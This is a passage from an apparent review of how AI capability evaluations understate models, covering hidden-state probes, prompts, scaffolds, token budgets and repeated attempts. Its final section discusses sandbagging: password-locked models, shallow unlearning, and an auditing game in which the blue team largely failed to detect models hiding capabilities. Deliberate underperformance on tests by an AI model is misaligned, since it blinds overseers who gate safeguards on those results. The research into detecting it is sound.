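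The size of the loss also varied between models with similar scores, much as it does between Venus and Mars. Llama's most probable answers were right 22.1% of the time and Gemma's 22.7%. With the missing answers added, the classifier reached 34.5% for Llama but only 27.6% for Gemma. (Gemma has the larger gap in K because K gives credit for a partly correct ranking, while only the top answer counts here.)

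### What the classifier may add

Unlike a microwave receiver measuring a planet's temperature, a classifier that reads a model's hidden states must be trained on labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it shows may come from that training rather than from the model. *Not One Belief* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe can learn the task itself and reveal little about what the hidden states encode.

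Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the 2,000 training questions, so the classifier could not have memorised who makes the B58. They trained it on a right and a wrong answer to each question, because otherwise it might have learned only to tell easy questions from hard ones. The model itself had written the wrong answers, which made it harder for the classifier to succeed by picking the answer the model was more likely to give. Halving the training set made little difference. The classifier's few thousand weights seem unlikely to hold facts about authors and record labels that were never in the training questions, although they could hold general hints about what right answers look like.

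In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the classifier itself supplies the knowledge, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. If it did, it should score about as well on events from after the models' release as on facts from the training text. Their linear classifiers scored 71% to 83% on the facts but only 51% to 64% on the later events. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had dropped every question about later events that any of the models ever answered correctly.

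They also looked at names that appeared exactly once in the training text. For these names, the classifier scored 84% on the smallest model, which got 54% of the multiple-choice questions right. The two numbers measure different things, and Ye and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, so the 30-point difference should not be read as a loss. For the largest model, the classifier's score was the same but accuracy was 68%, so more of the information the classifier could read was reaching the answers.

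Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) that most of this "hidden" knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

A classifier on the hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. This gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, but the "yes" score was always higher, so the model never answered "no". Requiring a larger gap for a "yes" answer, which changes a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the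 classifier's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point.

A misplaced dividing line can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change when the same amount is added to all of them. One of their external scores also resembles the yes-or-no comparison of Villuri and colleagues, and the classifier still outperformed it. The logic experiment does cast doubt on whether a gap of 40% would appear on other tasks or in larger models. Gekhman and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters and used only one wording of each question.

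A classifier can also succeed by using visible features of the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. Their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier that chose among four sampled answers found a correct one in 34 of 39 cases. A selector that used only features such as length and whether there was a final answer found one in 35. This is less of a problem for a test like the one about the Volvo B58, where all the candidates are short names.

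### Stored facts and recalled facts

Outsiders can't train classifiers on models whose developers keep the parameters private. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore separate storage from recall using answers alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each, and tested 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q is

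g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

and a model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The storage test gives the model the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one version, the model has to continue the text. In the other, the unfinished sentence is replaced by a question about the bassist, which the model has to answer. The fact counts as encoded, or stored, if the model passes either version.

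In the recall test, the researchers ask the model four questions without showing it the article. Two questions have the bassist as the answer and two have the band, with one of each pair worded formally and the other casually. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The researchers ran this test with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. They ran the storage test only without thinking, to make it harder for a model to work out the answer from other facts.

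GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking reduced these failures to 11–12%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without it. In small models, missing facts are the larger problem. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at its smallest size, 1 billion parameters, and 23% at its largest, 27 billion.

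Part of the gap between storage and recall follows from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two storage questions for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). The gap is 33 points even though all the questions are equally hard. In practice, results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so this effect should be smaller, but the headline figures alone are not enough to calculate how much smaller.

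Some of the paper's checks do not answer this objection. Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark as high as 0.99 and still found many recall failures, but a stricter mark itself makes it harder to pass all four questions. They also found that recall drops more than storage for facts from less-read Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and recalled 84.6% of those it stored. For the least popular pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. But if all the questions were equally hard and independent, a five-point gap in storage would produce a gap of about 40 points in recall, so the 21-point gap they observed could come from the definitions alone.

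Comparisons that keep the rule fixed are better evidence. The recall test uses the same four questions with and without thinking, so the definitions can't produce a difference between the two. In the strongest models, 10–20% of all facts passed only with thinking. This gain doesn't seem to come from more varied guessing, because the models trained to think became more consistent in giving the right answer. Thinking also recovered no more than about 20% of the facts that models had *not* stored. This suggests that it mostly helps models reach stored facts, although facts that are missing from a model may also be harder to work out.

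The models were also better at producing a link between two names in the order in which the article gives it. GPT-5 passed both questions asking for the later name in the article, such as Paterson, for 82.9% of stored facts, compared with 74% for the earlier name, such as the band. The models could still recognise the link in both directions. With four options to choose from, questions asking for the earlier name were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine of them.

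### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tried to find where in an answer recall fails. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. When a model got a question wrong, they started its reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. They based their main results on answers of at least two tokens, so that the first token would not give away the whole answer.

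On three sets of English questions, this cue corrected 40–50% of each model's errors, except in the three weakest models, where it corrected as little as a fifth. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first token alone fixed more errors than all the longer cues combined, so many of the model's failures seem to happen as it begins the answer.

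However, the cue carries information. Somebody who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. The cue supplies more information when the model had assigned the token a lower probability. A token with a probability of one in five supplies about 2.3 bits. A token ranked below the model's top thousand choices must have a probability below one in a thousand, so it supplies about 10 bits or more. The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the right token was the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it ranked below the top thousand. The cue therefore worked best where it supplied the least information, as one would expect if the model already had the answer.

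To control for guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped the cues, so that a question whose answer is "Paris" might get the start of "London" and vice versa. They matched the two starts by the probability the model assigned them, and used only questions where the right start was not among the model's own likely choices. If the cue merely narrowed down the options, the model should continue either start with equal confidence. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but the models may still have guessed in many individual cases.

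Two Llama models also tried each question 16 times with written reasoning and no cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had fixed in the smaller model, and for 62% in the larger. Across all errors, the figures were 59% and 47%. Some of these successes will be lucky, since one right answer in 16 was enough. But the models could also reach most of the cued answers without the cue.

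Testers can't easily use this to raise scores, because they need the right answer to supply the cue. When the researchers tried 36 possible first characters and chose the answer the model was most confident in, accuracy rose only about as much as with a standard search method. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

### From facts to skills

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar loss in something closer to a skill. Before a model can use tools well, it has to recognise whether a request needs outside information, a calculation, or an action such as booking a flight. Classifiers on the hidden states of four models identified all three needs correctly for 92.5–94.8% of requests. When asked to label the requests, the models themselves were right only 54–69% of the time.

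The comparison favours the classifiers, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the models saw four examples. Classifiers that used only the text of the request reached 83–86%, so most of the information was available in the wording. On requests with deliberately misleading words, the text-based classifiers fell to 36–39%, and those that used the models' hidden states fell to 58–62%. The hidden states therefore contained more than obvious word cues, but the experiment didn't test whether the models could then use the tools.

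Multi-step tasks differ from recalling a fact because the answer may not exist anywhere in the model until it has worked through the steps. Villuri and colleagues gave their smallest model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was correct. With two or three moves, a classifier on the hidden states ranked right end points above wrong ones 70% of the time, against 59% for the output scores. With four to six moves, the figures fell to 58% and 54%, barely better than guessing. The model had not worked out the position in these longer problems, so its hidden states held almost no information that was missing from the output.

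On the logic questions, more thinking raised the same small model's accuracy to 90%, well above the 81% from moving the dividing line. This suggests that the model was doing extra computation as well as expressing what it had already computed. So a model may still have the skill even if a classifier finds no answer in its hidden states, because it might reach the answer if it could write out the steps.

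## How prompts, tools and computing budgets change a score

The tester decides whether a model can write out its steps, how the questions are worded, which tools and how many attempts the model gets, and when the test stops. Each of these choices can lower a score even if the model conceals nothing. Rewording the questions usually changes a benchmark score by a few points, but in one set of hacking tests, a larger computing budget let the best models reliably finish tasks that take people about fourteen hours, up from about two.

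### Wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions from two benchmarks of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, wording each question in several ways. A language model wrote the new versions, and automatic checks removed any whose meaning had changed. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so that any change in an answer had to come from the wording.

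A model's accuracy was highest when one right answer on any wording of the prompt was enough, lower on the original wording alone, and lowest when the model had to be right on every wording. In some cases, accepting a right answer on any wording raised accuracy 30 points above the original score.

Overall scores hide most of this variation. With the original wording, a Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 16.9% of the questions right on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It scored the same when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two results differed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

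The any-wording figure is an unreliable measure of what a model knows because it rises automatically as testers add wordings. The model needs to succeed with only one of them, as in the storage test of Calderon and colleagues.

A benchmark's original wording does not put models at a particular disadvantage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original, possibly because the original problems were in their training data.

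Testers can recover a little of the loss without knowing the answers. When Faghih and colleagues told seven models to reword each question several times before answering it, six got more questions right. GPT-4.1's score rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the any-wording figures.

### Answer formats and refusals

Small changes in layout can matter more than changes in wording. Faghih and colleagues cite an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Grading errors can also lower a score. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored them, but a reader who saw only the first scores could not have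 told these answers from real failures.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model may decline a question that it would have got wrong anyway. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-3.5 left 51.3% of the questions unanswered. When Faghih and colleagues had it reword the questions first, that fell to 19.4%. Right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while wrong answers rose by 29 percentage points. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so GPT-3.5 had known the answers to very few of the questions it originally declined.

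A model may score low on a weapons test only because it was trained to refuse dangerous requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that AISI sometimes gets access to versions of models whose safeguards differ from those in the public versions.

### Scaffolds and tools

Some tasks are impractical without tools. One of AISI's biology tests requires a model to assemble a design from DNA sequences in an online database. A model with no web access would have to recite the sequences from memory, so a failure would be weak evidence about its understanding of biology.

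A scaffold supplies such tools and controls how the model uses them. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared it with two more structured designs. In one, the model has separate roles for planning the work, carrying it out and rating the progress. In the other, it writes a complete plan before it can use any tools. Starace ran five models with each scaffold on 139 questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

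The largest difference was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive, with differences of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

Some of the difference between the scaffolds may come from their tools, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool. Starace also turned off thinking in all the models to save money. With thinking on, a scaffold that makes a model plan may help less, because the model may already plan without it.

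METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds limited models' performance compared with commercial ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. It ran GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex and with Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and carries out the one it rates highest.

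The commercial programs did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR suggests that the commercial programs suit work that a person checks in on. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user to respond.

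A lot of engineering does not guarantee a better scaffold, but a poor scaffold can lower a model's score considerably. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software repair tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Token budgets

Most tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) stop after a fixed number of tokens. The total usually includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a long task can use many millions of tokens.

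McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the usual limits lower scores. They gave six models far larger budgets on five benchmarks, summarised old work to make room for new, and let the models submit more than one answer. A task counted as solved if any submission was right. The table shows the average gain when the budget was raised from the typical published limit to the new one.

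| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

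The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, each worth 8 points. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual limits were already generous. HealthBench's result is more surprising, since its limit rose more than 600-fold. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that writing more would not supply, but McFadyen and colleagues could not rule out a problem with the grading or the scaffold.

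Hacking tests show larger effects. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

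AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The budgets AISI actually used cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60.

A token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models on this network and on a simulated industrial control system (*Measuring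 AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, 2026). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

AISI also estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate for its shorter hacking tasks. For the best current models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI concludes that capability is a curve over computing budgets, not a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

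Even so, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes. Without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon from the tasks. AISI acknowledges that the limit "artificially lowers success rates", but says that it allows comparisons between models. Those comparisons are fair only if the limit lowers each model's success rate by about the same amount. Otherwise, it could hide the lead of a model that makes better use of long tasks, much as effective temperature ranks Venus below Earth.

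### Repeated attempts

A tester can also spend a budget on many separate attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and about a 95% chance in 3,000. A test with one attempt per task would almost certainly record a failure.

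This calculation applies to a single task. If a model averages 0.1% over a benchmark, it might have a one-in-a-thousand chance on every task, and 1,000 attempts at each would then solve about 63% of the tasks. Or it might always solve one task in a thousand and never solve the rest, so more attempts wouldn't raise the score. The average is the same in both cases, so a tester has to repeat individual tasks to tell them apart.

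Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten shorter attempts raised the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67% to 70%. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was probably smaller because a software task needs a long run of connected work and a short attempt ends too soon.

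Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which is a much stronger objection to using it for multiple-choice questions than for open answers. On a test with four options per question, random guessing will give the right answer at least once in ten attempts for 94% of the questions. If the answer is an eight-digit number, a model guessing such numbers at random would have about a one in 90,000 chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts.

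A second objection, which applies even when no attempt is a guess, is that picking out the right answer takes information. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, identifying it takes about 10 bits. A benchmark's grader gets those bits from the answer key. Without the key, much of the gain from repeated attempts can disappear. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on stored facts, a classifier that chose among 1,000 answers raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

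McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a checker. After each submission, they told the model whether its answer was right in half of the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with feedback on correctness and 9 without it. The 9-point figure overstates the gain without feedback, because the grader gave credit for any right answer among the submissions. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

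Whether the higher figure counts as capability depends on whether real users can also check the model's answers. A programmer can run the tests, and a hacker can see whether the password worked. In those cases, pass@k is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent person could achieve, as long as failed attempts take little time or money and do not alert anyone. But a patient who receives ten different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which one is correct.

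### The best model for each question

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of choosing the best of several attempts by one model to attempts by many models. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Always sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would raise the average to 88.8%. Having a free and perfect judge choose among ten attempts from every model would raise it to 95.2%.

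The paper's subtitle describes this as benchmarks missing "82% of model performance", but the 82% is an average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark. This average gives a lot of weight to tests that the best model had nearly solved. The average error rate across the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

The lucky-guess objection is strong for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Using the perfect judge raised the score from 94% to 100%, but with 210 attempts at each question, random guessing would also have reached 100%. The coding benchmarks are better evidence, because a program that passes its tests is rarely a lucky guess. On BigCodeBench, accuracy rose from 35.8% for the best model to 77.5% with the judge.

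Choosing the model with the best record on each question also biases the score upward. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries ten times. The luckiest will get about eight right, an observed success rate of about 80%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this effect in the 88.8% figure. On BigCodeBench, the correction lowered the estimated accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%.

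These results suggest that users could get more from the available models together than the best single score indicates, but they do not show that any particular model's score was too low. If model A can answer a question and model B cannot, choosing A for that question is not evidence that B can do more than its score indicates.

### Published scores

AISI wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to make its own elicitation more consistent. Under the protocol, researchers must start with a baseline and a small pilot study, try a range of prompts, check that the model is using its tools properly, and fix obvious failures. They must also keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the prompts and scaffolds, and report methods that did not work. AISI says elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and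 colleagues reached similar figures in a 2023 survey, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, but the models they covered are now several generations old.

Many academic papers report too little for readers to judge how thorough the elicitation was. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574. Of the full texts that tested models that can think before they answer, only 21.2% stated whether thinking was on or off.

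The models were often out of date as well. Gringras and Salahshoor ranked them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The true lag may be smaller. Most papers did not state when they ran their tests, so the audit had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the typical lag was 3.52 points. Those papers may have come from more careful researchers, in which case 3.52 would be too low for the rest.

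An old model's score can be accurate for that model, but readers are wrong to take it as a measure of what AI in general can do. The wording of the papers often encourages this mistake. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a whole. If a paper finds that a cheap 2024 model is bad at diagnosis with thinking off and no web search, readers may then take it as evidence that AI cannot diagnose patients.

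Several small losses can also combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and the effects multiplied, 39% would remain. They present this as an illustration, because real losses interact. For example, extra tokens may make up for a weak scaffold, or a model without a calculator may work out the sum in writing.

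### Newer models

Some of these losses appear to be shrinking. Faghih and colleagues found that the difference between any-wording and original accuracy was largest for models of moderate accuracy and smaller for the strongest. The smaller difference is partly unavoidable, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. But larger Qwen-3 models also gave more consistent answers across wordings, and thinking improved consistency further.

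McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into separate attempts also helps newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Scaffolds may also be helping newer models less. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one, and the difference has since narrowed, according to AISI. It cautions that the benchmark may have become too easy, or that scaffold designers may not have caught up with the latest models.

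Starace's results suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GPT-5.5, also among the strongest models, gained very little, so the effect seems to depend more on the model family than on general ability.

The clearest evidence that the gap is growing comes from token budgets. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best current models from 2 hours to 14. The second gain is more than three times as large in hours, but only slightly larger as a ratio (sevenfold against sixfold). In AISI's more informative comparison over time, the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was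 about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the ratio has been growing too.

These findings are compatible. Newer models are less likely to fail a short question because of its wording, and they need fewer retries, so wording and retries are becoming smaller sources of error on short questions. Newer models can also keep making progress on a long task after an older model would have stalled, so a fixed token limit increasingly understates both how long a task the best models can complete and how quickly they are improving.

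## Models that hold back on tests

A small token budget or a badly worded prompt lowers a model's score no matter who runs the test. A model could also score low because it is being tested, whereas a planet's radiation does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars that emitted far less pollution in official tests than on the road, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case as a precedent for hiding a model's abilities from auditors.

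Sandbagging means hiding a capability by underperforming in an evaluation. The term comes from sport, where it means deliberately playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because many developers plan to add safeguards once a model does well enough on those tests.

Either the developer or the model could be the cause. A dishonest developer might train a model to fail an auditor's test, and researchers openly do something similar to study the problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) contrasts such deliberate training with model-initiated sandbagging, which emerges from objectives or behaviour the model learned in training.

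### Other causes of a low score

A low score on a test of dangerous biology, for example, has at least four possible explanations:

| Cause | Does the model have the capability? | Is the loss specific to tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Often | No, ordinary users meet it too |
| Shallow unlearning | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Inability | No | There is no loss |

Refusals are usually visible, so testers can allow for them. On some tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra*. Under that rule, a model that answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and refused 25 would score 65, a deliberately generous figure. When Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Mythos Preview, it instead examined a "helpful-only" version of the model for biology tasks,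 which is less prone to refuse, according to the reference page *Sandbagging*.

Unlearning is training that aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which many such methods only hid the knowledge, and unusual prompts brought it back. A developer who saw the low score after unlearning could sincerely believe the knowledge was gone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists shallow unlearning among the ways a developer might cause sandbagging by mistake. Another is training a model not to refuse openly, since it might then give poor answers to the same questions instead.

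Inability is the hardest explanation for a low score to rule out, but a multiple-choice score far below chance can do it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychologists, who use it to check whether patients are feigning symptoms. Somebody who guesses at 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right on average, and ten or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A score of ten therefore suggests more knowledge than a score of 25, because the person probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

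The check works in only one direction, because a model may score near chance through either ignorance or concealment. When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain positions in the list rather than avoiding right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. That pattern shows that the model is behaving oddly, but it reveals little about what the model could have answered.

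### Models with a known hidden capability

A laboratory can check an infrared thermometer by pointing it at a heated black body of known temperature. Elicitation methods need a similar check on a model whose abilities are known, because nobody knows how much an ordinary model can do.

Greenblatt and colleagues made such a check possible with password-locked models. They trained a capable model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the example showed a strong model's answer, and when it did not, the example showed a much weaker model's answer. After this training, the score with the password shows what the model is hiding. The researchers could then try to bring out the capability without using the password, and see how much they had recovered:

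share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance.

They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For most tasks, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a far less capable model. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, called demonstrations, many of them written by GPT-4.

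On tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and in some cases training on one subject unlocked subjects with a different password. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so most of the gain must have come from an ability the model already had.

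The quality of the demonstrations limited what the method could recover. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, however many answers they trained on. If a very capable model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who can write demonstrations for it, fine-tuning may recover only part of that ability, and testers won't have a score obtained with a password to show them the shortfall.

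Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the method Li and Liu analysed, which trains a model with rewards and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance on the two programming tasks but did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model gave hardly any right answers to reward.

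Later researchers made the locks harder to open. Taylor and colleagues report that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on such models. Fine-tuning still brought out the hidden capabilities, but activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs, failed on the models with strengthened locks.

### The auditing game

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an auditor would not know which models had been locked, and would also have to avoid accusing honest ones. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI published the results of a contest that tested this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

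Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three were benign, although the red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses.

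In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and train classifiers on the hidden states, but they could not train the models themselves. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model and at most 50% confident about each benign one. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the team to exaggerate their confidence.

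| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence that it was, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. They accused all three benign models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had seen nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, but Cedar was sandbagging. Changing the prompt did not help either, because many prompts raised the benign models' scores as much as the sandbagging models' scores, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the task. A deception classifier gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but it also gave false alarms on other models, and the team did not trust it enough to use it.

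The blue team's expectations strongly influenced its judgement of Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team had Llama 3.1 8B itself as a trusted model for comparison, yet was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging. It had expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model and grew suspicious when Yew wasn't.

In phase two, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration, written by a version of Claude Opus, from the test in question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its mind about Cedar and Maple. But it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking puzzle. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its hacking score, and the team wrongly cleared it. The team ended up right about two of the five models. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so a single game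 with five models cannot provide a reliable detection rate.

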